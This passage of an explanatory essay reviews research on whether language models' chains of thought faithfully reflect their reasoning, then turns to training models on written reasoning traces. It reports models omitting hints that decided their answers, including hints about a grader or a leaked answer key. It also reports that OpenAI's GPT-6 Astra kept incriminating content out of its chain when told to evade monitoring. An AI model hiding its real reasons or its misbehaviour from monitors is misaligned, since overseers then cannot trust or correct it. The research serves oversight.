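4. A judge, which is another language model, reads the chain and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

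Across 10,276 such cases, the chains acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do reliably better. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claimed | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
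| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend a good deal on the method. Young also used a second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases and then used three other language models to assess the unclear cases. Its overall rate was 82.6%, and its rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, was 98.9%, compared with 68.3% from the main judge. The two procedures partly measured different things, because a chain can mention a professor's opinion without identifying it as the reason for the answer. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double what Chen and colleagues found, and Young's more explicit hints may explain some of the difference.

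Some answers might also have changed because the prompt was worded differently, not because of what the hint claimed. This is a smaller problem than in the study of word pairs and detergents, where about half the people would have given the expected answer anyway. A model that switches from its own answer to the specific wrong answer in the hint has probably responded to the hint. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but it is safe to conclude that models sometimes omit a decisive influence, as people do when they explain their choices.

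A reader who sees only the model's final reply learns even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its replies.

How often a chain mentions a hint also depends on how the model was trained. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on multiplication and division problems, each of which came with a guess from "a Stanford professor" that was right three times out of four. When they rewarded the model for correct answers, its accuracy levelled off at around 75%, the score it would get by copying the guess, and its chains seldom mentioned the guess. They then tried training methods that weakened the direct route from question to answer, for example by letting only the words of the chain directly shape what the model learned. The chains mentioned the guess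 much more often, but under most of these methods the model was still copying it, and accuracy stayed near 75%.

### Changing a step in the text

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether Claude models used the steps they wrote down, which a hint test can't show. The researchers cut the chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded passages. The answers depended heavily on the chain in some tasks and very little in others. According to Amii, experiments of this kind found large drops in accuracy on difficult tests, particularly when the mistake came early. On easier tests, deleting the whole chain made little difference.

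Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at the role of difficulty. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In some cases they changed a number, such as a 2 to a 7. In others they inserted a false statement, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, these shares of the continuations ended in a wrong answer:

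| | School word problems | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The arithmetic was much harder for the model than the word problems. Altering a number was about 16 times as likely to spoil the answer in the arithmetic, whereas the kind of mistake the researchers planted hardly mattered in the word problems. The pattern also appeared within one set of multiple-choice questions in the same format, where the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category. Jia and Mu consider this their cleanest evidence, because human checkers disagreed with some of the labels on the hardest set of tasks.

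Jia and Mu describe the chain of thought as decorative on easy tasks and load-bearing on hard ones, but their evidence doesn't fully support "decorative". A correct answer after a planted mistake doesn't show that the model ignored its chain, because the model may have noticed the mistake and used the rest of the text to correct it. Jia and Mu tried to separate these corrections from cases where the model carried on as if the mistake weren't there, but the proportion that their automatic judge put in the second group ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. A hard problem may also make a planted mistake harder to notice. The wrong answers that followed planted mistakes are still good evidence that text can steer a model on hard tasks.

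A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 went wrong much less often, even on tasks where its accuracy was low. Its training seems to have taught it to check its work. By this test, its chains seem to matter less than Gemma's, but a model that rereads and corrects its text may rely on that text more.

### Changing the numbers behind a step

The model also reads any edited word, so a changed answer may only show that the model responded to the edit. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the words unchanged and altering the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes each word.

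Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with chains of look-ups about made-up things. The following names are invented, but the procedure is theirs:

1. The prompt states that the blick of Dax is Wug, the florp of Wug is Zeb and the florp of Tol is Kem. The model has to find the florp of the blick of Dax. It writes "Step 1: Wug", then "Step 2: Zeb".
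2. In a second version of the prompt, the blick of Dax is Tol. The model writes "Step 1: Tol", and the researchers save its activations at that word.
3. They return to the first version and insert the saved activations at the word "Wug". The visible text still reads "Wug".
4. If the model now answers "Kem", the activations at step 1 must have carried the result that the model used in step 2.

In Qwen3-4B, a small model, swapping the activations produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of the steps, while inserting the same activations at a random place did so for 11.3%. Editing the written word did so for 88.2%. For 111 steps, the answer changed only when the researchers edited the text, and for 14, it changed only when they swapped the activations.

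Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often a model's answer depends on a stated step, especially in short, easy chains. The activation test may understate it, because it replaces the numbers at only one layer and leaves information about the original word in the layers below. Even swapping the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time. The true figure may lie between the two tests' results, but by either measure most of the written steps affected the answer.

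Difficulty had a different effect here from the one Jia and Mu found. For Qwen3-4B, the share of steps that carried the result was about the same whether the problem took two look-ups or six. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68% to 30%, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied less on its written steps when the problem was harder. The test counts a step only if the model goes on to reach one particular answer, and a weak model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer chain. The text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so it must have fallen steeply too. This suggests that Qwen3-1.7B often made mistakes after either kind of change.

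Made-up look-ups have steps that fit in a single word, and most reasoning doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used questions in logic, science and school mathematics. They analysed activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates them into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They compared the features that were active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain, then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the effect:

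Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

If the probability of the model's answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. Removing the shared features generally made the probability much lower, while removing the same number of other active features barely changed it. So the chain and the direct answer drew on some of the same concepts, and these concepts influenced the answer. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of their influence, which varied between layers.

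Some influential concepts never appeared in the text, though such omissions are not always worrying. In a question about Chinese folk art, one of the active features related to translating Chinese into English. A feature like this can help a model process a question without being a reason for its answer, as a person's knowledge of grammar does. Wang and colleagues tested only cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, so their results provide little evidence about problems that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

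Measuring whether a model needed its chain of thought to reach an answer is difficult, even with full access to the model. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One measure, which blocked the model's access to its chain and recorded how much the answer shifted, ranked the two models in the wrong order. This is probably because the hint was still in the prompt, so a model that had openly used it in the chain could also reach the hinted answer without the chain. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each word's activations ranked the models correctly, but a comparison of only two models is a weak test.

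### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even if most steps carry some weight, a reader still has to work out which ones made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model just before a step, letting it finish 50 times, and then doing the same just after the step. The importance of the step is

Q − V

where V is the share of runs from before the step that reach the model's original answer, and Q is the share from after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about possibly having made a mistake. The earlier one, about the set-up of the problem, had no effect. The later one, about the coordinates of a point, exposed a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%, or from roughly 26 runs in 50 to 47.

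Steps like this were rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the share by more than ten percentage points, and only 1.8% of the steps by the model they studied most closely met this standard. They then had other language models pick out the consequential steps from the text, and scored them on a scale that rewards finding the right steps without raising false alarms. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect model would score only about 0.5 to 0.6. Models specially trained for the task scored between 0.07 and 0.10 on chains that ended in a correct answer. They scored nearly 0.3 on chains that ended in a wrong answer, partly because the consequential step was often the one in which the wrong answer first appeared. Models without the training did much worse.

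The readers were all language models, so a mathematician might spot the turning points more often. But the models were capable, and using larger ones for the trained readers brought little improvement. This suggests that the text often contains few clues to which steps mattered.

Du and colleagues also found that stronger models owed most of their advantage to problems on which they were likely to succeed from the first step. When Qwen3-1.7B used its extended reasoning mode, the share of responses that started this way rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this to mean that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". That doesn't follow, because each of the 50 runs included all the writing that came after the first step. If a student never makes mistakes in long division, her chance of getting the right answer is already 100% before she writes anything, so no line can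 improve it, but she still needs the lines to finish. Du and colleagues make a similar point about logical expressions, where an essential step can score zero.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

However, a 2026 study by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, found that models often keep producing text long after they have committed to an answer. A reader may mistake this later text for deliberation.

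A hint can settle the answer even earlier. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. The share of its chains with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% without a hint to 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. This complicates the hint test, because a chain may count as faithful for mentioning the hint even though none of its steps affected the answer.

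The effect of planted mistakes also fits this pattern. Jia and Mu found that a mistake a quarter of the way through the chain led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a mistake three-quarters of the way through. Part of this decline occurs because a late mistake has fewer steps left to affect. But readers can't discount the end of a chain. The remark that exposed the wrong sign in the geometry problem came about 300 steps in, after the model had made a similar remark to no effect.

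### When the model has to write

The best argument for trusting chains of thought starts from tasks that a model can't do without them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the result of the previous step. In a treasure hunt, for example, each card names the next drawer to open, and nobody can tell in advance how many drawers there will be. In symbols, s<sub>k</sub> = f<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k−1</sub>), where s<sub>k</sub> is what the searcher knows after k steps and f<sub>k</sub> is the step determined by the previous result.

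A transformer can follow only so many cards in one pass, so on a long hunt it has to write down where it has got to. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that an idealised transformer can carry out any computation of a given number of steps if it may write that many tokens. The argument for reading chains of thought then runs as follows:

1. The task requires more steps in sequence than the model can perform in one pass.
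2. The model does the task reliably.
3. It must therefore have passed intermediate results from one pass to the next.
4. In an ordinary transformer, it can do this only through the text.
5. The text therefore contains information about how the model reached the answer.

The experiments by He and colleagues, in which erasing the chain reduced small models to guessing, support this argument. Du and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues as evidence that chains tend to be faithful when the model can't perform well without them. Most of the famous examples of unfaithful chains come from multiple-choice questions with a planted answer, which a model can answer without any intermediate steps. Extending those results to a proof or a long calculation would require further evidence.

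However, the argument does not show that the written reasoning is complete. It shows that the text must contain intermediate results, but not that it must contain the reasons for choosing one step over another. In the supplier example, the text would have to include the yearly totals but not the reason for assuming 2%. The argument also does not show that a person could decode the results, although the look-up experiments found written steps that meant what they appeared to mean.

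It can also be hard to tell whether a task meets the first condition. A calculation that one model has to write out may be short enough for a stronger model to do in a single pass. Whether a model meets the fourth condition depends on its design, since some designs allow latent reasoning, in which a model carries out more steps without writing them down.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's *monitorability*, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model's technical documentation, a "substantial decrease" compared with previous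 models.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can leave out of its chain under instruction and are weaker evidence about what it leaves out in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The monitoring results don't show whether Astra's answers depend less on the text than its predecessor's did, or whether the text is just as necessary but less complete. Testing this would require altering Astra's chains and seeing whether its answers changed.

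Some press reports claimed that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps between one written word and the next. If they are right, the design would weaken the argument from necessity. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's results, but were more worried that other companies would take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

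## Can an ability be rebuilt from written reasoning?

A chain of thought that leaves out why a model chose its answer might still teach another model to solve similar problems, just as cooks can follow a recipe without knowing how anyone came up with it.

### Paying writers for their thoughts

In 2021 MIRI set out to have people write this kind of teaching material. Its Visible Thoughts Project offered $20,000 for each of the first ten transcripts it accepted and $1 million for the next hundred. The transcripts recorded text adventures, in which a player types what a character does and a game master describes what happens next. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make it easier to understand. The training might also make the model more capable, though that wasn't the goal. The thoughts had to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards.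 If the training worked, a reader could use the thoughts to predict what was about to happen and edit them to change the story.

Each transcript was to have about 1,000 steps, and a typical step went like this:

1. The game master writes down their thoughts, in about 250 words.
2. They write the passage that the player will read, in about 50 words.
3. The player types an action, such as "get closer".
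4. If the action is ambiguous, the game master works out in writing what the player meant.
5. The game master restates the action as part of the story.

In MIRI's sample, the player is at a magical academy and hears a shout. The thoughts record that a student, Morven, has just met a zombie, and that the player's room-mate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The player sees only Lior's remark that the shout sounded like Morven. MIRI's guide for writers distinguishes "Watsonian" thoughts, about events in the fictional world, from "Doylist" thoughts, about the needs of the story. For example, Dr Watson would say he met the thief because the thief was walking home from the pub, while Conan Doyle would say his characters were stuck and needed a clue.

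People who tried the format complained about it. One found that deciding which brackets to put around each thought was itself a thought, which went unrecorded and interrupted the writing. They also said that a game master's actual thoughts are often non-verbal and don't come as a bulleted list. Another concluded from the examples MIRI had accepted that it really wanted the common-sense facts that models tended to miss, written down afterward. But someone who tried adding thoughts to a finished story found this much harder than thinking first and then writing the passage.

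In one sample, two writers took turns so that neither wrote both a thought and the passage that followed from it. If the thoughts left out something important, the other writer would notice at once. This checks whether the thoughts are enough to continue the story, but they could pass without resembling what the first writer had been thinking.

MIRI estimated that one transcript would take a skilled author two months. It paid $5,320 for the first partial transcript it accepted, which had 266 steps, or $20 a step. MIRI later offered $10 a step, stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project on 31 May 2024. The closing notice includes no results from training a model. The project therefore showed that people find such records slow and awkward to write, but not whether training a model on them would have worked.

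### Learning from correct answers

By then, models were writing out their reasoning without MIRI's transcripts. In January 2022, researchers at Google had reported that large models solved more problems if the prompt included a few examples with the steps written out. The later reasoning models, which write at length before answering, owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Its training repeated this cycle:

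1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It also checks that the model has put its reasoning in the required place.
3. The program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts.
4. Training makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

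The third step uses the formula

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the reward for an attempt, m is the average reward for the group and s is the standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the correct attempt gets an A of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the reasoning makes sense.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek had not given it any examples of this.

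So nobody needs to collect records of human thinking to train a model to reason about mathematics. But R1-Zero began as a model that had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which would have included textbooks, proofs and worked solutions, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to reason if people had never written down their reasoning. The method also depends on answers that a program can check. No program can reliably check whether a zombie attack makes a good story, so MIRI's transcripts might still have been useful for the task they covered.

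R1-Zero's chains were often hard to read, and they mixed languages. To produce its main model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand examples that were easier to read, which people had helped tidy up. These examples were close to what MIRI had wanted from human writers. The model had learned to solve the problems without human writers' help, but it needed examples to make its reasoning readable.

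### Training on another model's reasoning

Once one model can reason, developers can use its traces to train another in a process called distillation. As *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, a "teacher" model produces reasoning traces and answers for a set of problems, and a smaller "student" learns from them. In the simplest version, training raises the probability the student gives to each next token in the teacher's trace, so the student may also learn to copy the teacher's filler.

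DeepSeek compared this with reinforcement learning on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The version trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, while the version trained on about 800,000 of the larger model's written outputs scored 72.6%.

Far fewer traces can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early. *LIMO*, published a few days later, reported that training on about 800 examples worked better than training on over 100,000 less carefully chosen ones. The paper argued that the model already had the mathematical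 knowledge and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, went down to 20 examples and also tested whether people could write them. They recruited former mathematics competitors, who were now students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. The volunteers revised their solutions three times. One revision added phrases such as "But wait..." to mark mistakes, and another added simple special cases. The researchers trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, on different sets of solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems:

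| Training examples | Number of examples | Correct on a single attempt | Correct by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces from a reasoning model | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| Traces from a reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Solutions from an ordinary model | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
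| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |

An ordinary mathematics model more than twice as large scored 11.7% on a single attempt. The smaller model beat that score with twenty traces from a reasoning model, but didn't come close with any of the human versions.

The volunteers weren't thinking aloud, so this result is weak evidence that people leave out the important part of their thinking. Du and colleagues noticed that the volunteers usually wrote up a solution after finding it informally, and often gave a conclusion before the steps that supported it. The reasoning model wrote down each step as it came. A recording of the volunteers at work, including false starts, would have been a better test of human reasoning as training material.

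The style of the human solutions may also have made them hard for the student model to learn from. When another model edited the fourth version, accuracy on a single attempt more than doubled, even though the same people had written the solutions. The successful traces came from a reasoning model in the same family as the student, which may have made them easier to copy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the traces in *s1* came from a different company's model and still worked.

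### Does the trace carry the skill or bring it out?

Twenty traces can't contain much mathematics. They may have taught the student a skill it lacked. Or they may have changed how it approached problems, many of which it could already solve but seldom did.

Letting the untrained student try each problem many times helps to separate these explanations. A student with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training then lets it solve the problem every time, the training has mostly brought out an ability it already had. If the student never solved the problem in thousands of attempts before training, the training is more likely to have added a new ability.

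Yang Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the originals on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the originals caught up and often overtook them. The originals may have reached some answers by luck, so the number of attempts they needed to catch up is only a rough guide to their ability. Distilled models could solve problems that the originals could not. Drawing on this work, *NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues that a teacher's traces can add new ways of reasoning to a student, whereas reinforcement learning alone does not.

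The small sets of examples seem to draw out an ability the student already has more than they teach a new one. The same traces didn't help when Du and colleagues gave them to versions of the student with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. With the 32-billion-parameter student, the traces still worked when the researchers varied the difficulty of the problems, the length of the traces and even whether the answers were correct.

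In another 2025 experiment, Dacheng Li and colleagues deliberately damaged traces before training a student on them. Traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points compared with correct ones. Removing words associated with reasoning also had little effect, but deleting or shuffling steps did much more harm. The student therefore seems to have learned more about how a long solution fits together, including when to try something and when to check it, than about any particular piece of mathematics. This transfer only works if the student can already do most of the individual steps. Human readers of instructions also need skills that the text doesn't teach.

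Subbarao Kambhampati's research group trained models from scratch to find routes through mazes, using traces from a standard search program that record which squares it considered. In one version, they paired each maze with the trace from a different maze but kept the correct route as the answer. These models performed about as well as those trained on the right traces, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

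Neither explanation fits this result, because the models started with no skill to bring out, and a trace about the wrong maze can't show how to search the right one. They may have learned mainly from the correct routes. The extra text may also have given them more rounds of computation before answering, whatever its content. Better accuracy after training on traces is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned the reasoning in them, unless researchers also test it on traces with the reasoning removed or scrambled.

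### Writing the reasoning after the answer

If traces can teach without being correct, they may not need to be original either. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a method called STaR, in which a model writes part of its own training material after seeing the answer:

1. The model tries to answer a question, writing its reasoning first.
2. If it gets the answer wrong, the researchers show it the correct one and have it write reasoning that leads there.
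3. They remove the hint and train the model on the question, reasoning and answer, as if it had worked out the answer unaided.

A 6-billion-parameter model scored 60.0% on multiple-choice common-sense questions when trained only on the answers. Training it on the reasoning from its own successful attempts raised the score to 68.8%, and adding reasoning written with the help of the answers raised it to 72.5%.

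In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that on several benchmarks, student models trained on reasoning written after the fact matched or beat those trained on the teacher's original reasoning. They acknowledge that better accuracy doesn't show that the original reasoning has been recovered.

A method can be worth learning even if it didn't produce the answer, as with the two rules for the Catalan numbers. If someone tells you only that 17 × 45 = 765, you might guess that they added 17 × 40 and 17 × 5 when they actually subtracted 3 × 45 from 20 × 45. You could still teach a child to multiply your way.

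The same point applies to a model's chain of thought, and it can be written as

P(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer and z is a possible chain of thought. For each possible chain, the formula multiplies the probability that the model writes it by the probability that the model then answers correctly, and it adds up the results. The teacher's original chain is only one term in this sum, and training can increase the total by making any useful chain more likely.

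A chain can end in the right answer and still not be useful. Someone who has already seen 765 might write, "It should be 765, and 765 ÷ 17 is 45, so that's right." The arithmetic is correct, but it won't help a student who has to find 765. A useful reconstruction has to start from the information the student will have. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues found that telling a model to justify a given answer can make its traces worse for distillation.

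Reasoning can also be written after the fact for tasks where no program can check the answer. A 2026 method called REverse-Engineered Reasoning starts with good finished responses to open-ended tasks and constructs reasoning that could have led to them. Applied to fiction, it would produce something like MIRI's transcripts without asking authors what they had been thinking. However, the thoughts would always come after the writing, a fault that one of MIRI's contributors complained about.

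### Asking an expert to spell it out

Some researchers still want the thoughts of a particular expert. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, argue that experts who write alone skip whatever seems obvious to them and polish away their false starts. They propose a recorded conversation with a second person, who knows enough to follow the expert but not enough to share all the same assumptions:

1. The pair choose one of the expert's decisions to discuss.
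2. The expert explains it aloud, and the questioner asks about any step that seems to be missing.
3. At a pause, the questioner may change a condition that the expert has relied on without mentioning it, and ask what would follow.
4. The questioner decides when to stop, because the expert may think the explanation is complete too early.
5. Someone transcribes the conversation, removes small talk and most of the questions, and turns it into a continuous piece of reasoning that keeps the hesitations and corrections.

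For example, a crime writer might say that the detective must find the letter in chapter ten because the reader needs to have met the sister by then. The questioner could ask what would change if the reader already suspected the sister. If the writer replies that the letter would have to come earlier, she has revealed an assumption about what readers know that she might never have mentioned otherwise.

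Zou and Xu tested the method on decisions about detective and mystery fiction. They compared 20 pieces of reasoning from dialogues with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models, which weren't told which were which, scored every piece from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Dialogue | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, such as hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness of the steps | 2.91 | 2.63 |
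| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Testing claims against changed conditions | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information were statistically significant. The design of the comparison nearly guaranteed the naturalness result, because people hesitate and correct themselves when they speak, the editing rules preserved these features, and the scoring rewarded them.

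The score for unstated premises matters most to the claim that dialogue brings out tacit knowledge, and the dialogue did no better on that score. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given the expert credit for technical terms that implied several premises at once. They also suggest that this expert was unusually good at explaining things in writing, and that a trained questioner would draw out more. These possibilities justify another experiment, but they don't make this result evidence that the method works.

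The two authors were also the two participants, so the results may not apply to dialogue in general. The judges had only the text, so they could tell whether a premise was on the page, but not whether it had influenced the expert's decision or whether a more important one was still missing. In the study of surgeons, the researchers had a separate list of steps to compare the answers with, so they could show that questioning drew out more steps.

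Nobody trained a model on the pieces for this experiment. In early trials for a companion study, small models trained on about a hundred transcripts kept writing dialogue even when the prompt asked for prose, so they had at least learned the format. To find out whether they had learned any of the expert's judgement, researchers would have to give them new plots and see whether they chose better than models trained only on what the expert wrote.

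## Does wordless human skill show that written traces miss the intelligence?

People who doubt that a transcript could ever carry an expert's judgement often argue from human skill. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Skilled people act intelligently without putting their thoughts into words.
2. Their intelligence must therefore lie in something other than words, and whatever they say or write is at most a translation of it.
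3. Language models resemble people in this respect.
4. A model's written reasoning therefore leaves out its intelligence.

Andrea Gregor de Varda, who studies language and the brain at MIT, makes a cautious version of this argument in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. He notes that models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He infers from this that the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form, "similar to how humans don't use language to think".

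People can exercise some skills without words. Chess players found tactics while repeating a syllable, and three men with severe aphasia could still calculate. But skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than weaker ones before a putt, and people seem to need some kind of symbol to keep track of exact quantities. Because the claim holds only for some people doing some things, it can only support a conclusion about some written traces.

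The second step is weaker, because being able to do something without words doesn't show that words don't help when people use them. A review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gives an example from colour vision. Russian has two words for blue, and Russian speakers are faster at telling those two blues apart. The advantage disappears if they have to do a verbal task at the same time. They can still see the difference without the words, so language helps with this task but isn't necessary for it.

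### Intuition and the next word

The third step depends on how alike people and models are. The AI researcher Leo Gao compares a model's immediate answer to human intuition, such as finding a word in a language you speak fluently or making a first guess at why a program has crashed. He compares its chain of thought to explicit reasoning, in which people seem to choose each step consciously. He also describes a third kind of human reasoning, in which he immerses himself in a problem, stops thinking about it and has an insight later. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because it computes nothing between finishing one word and starting the next.

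*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) makes the same comparison, using psychologists' names for fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). It tested models on trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Chains of thought helped, but ChatGPT models solved most of the questions even when told to answer as briefly as possible. Models can evidently solve by "intuition" some problems that most people have to stop and think about.

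The comparison is a fair description of how the two kinds of answer look from outside. It breaks down in two places.

A model writing a 500-token chain of thought makes 500 quick judgements of the same kind as an immediate answer, each with its own unwritten computation, so its explicit reasoning involves intuition at every token. A single judgement may also involve several steps. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose activations appeared to go through intermediate reasoning steps even though it had no training in writing chains of thought. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* reports more tentative evidence that a prompt's wording can push a model towards the considered answer or the tempting one before it writes anything.

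The other difference is that a model's text returns to it as input, whereas an interpreter can mistranslate a sentence without changing what the speaker says next. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited one written step in a model's chain, its answer usually changed to match. Talking can affect a person's thinking too, as the insight problems showed, but an ordinary language model depends on its text to carry results forward.

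The unwritten computation behind each word supports the argument's conclusion that a chain always leaves something out. But the text also returns as input, so the argument is wrong to assume that the chain is merely a translation.

### Tasks on which thinking harms people

If models resembled people closely enough for the argument to work, written reasoning should harm them on the tasks where verbal thinking harms people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this. They took six tasks from psychology, made many new versions of each, and gave them to models with and without a chain of thought:

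| Task | Effect of verbal thinking on people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern | Less accurate | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% correct |
| Matching a face | Less accurate | GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower | GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Less accurate | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of problems; Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
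| Judging when water in a tilted glass will reach the rim | Less accurate than imagining the movement | No significant change |
| Choosing the best of four flats | Worse choices than after a distraction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 50% to 62% on the closest choices |

The harm carried over to models on the first three tasks. In the letter task, the model saw 15 strings produced by the same hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them. A very simple version might show TXS, TXXS and TXXXS, then ask about TXVS. In most of the nine comparisons, models did clearly worse with a chain of thought, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally badly either way. The largest gap was for OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off. It scored 36 percentage points below GPT-4o answering at once. Because those are two different models, GPT-4o's own drop with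 a chain of thought is better evidence.

All six models tested on faces did worse with a chain of thought, although one model's drop could easily have been due to chance. This resembles verbal overshadowing in people, but the models had no distracting task between seeing the face and choosing a match. Two of the models also scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

In the task with exceptions, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique number plate. GPT-4o soon sorted all ten correctly when it answered directly, presumably by matching plates. With a chain of thought, it kept looking for a general rule and still got only about eight right after 15 rounds. The chain of thought did no harm when the researchers firmly told the model to match the plates, so the trouble in this task came from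 what the model wrote about rather than from the writing itself.

Liu and colleagues explain the other three results by differences between people and models. The people in the original contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it. People do better with the glasses when they imagine tilting them, but a model has no experience of movement to draw on, and the models did poorly on this task in both conditions. The flats overload human memory, since people saw 48 statements for four seconds each. A model can look back at every statement and add up the good and bad points. (Llama 3.1 often failed to give any answer after deliberating about the flats, so its scores collapsed.)

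These explanations are sensible, but they can fit either result. If a task harms both people and models, the researchers can attribute that to a shared limitation, and if it doesn't, to a difference between them. They concede that the changes they made when adapting the tasks might explain the mismatches.

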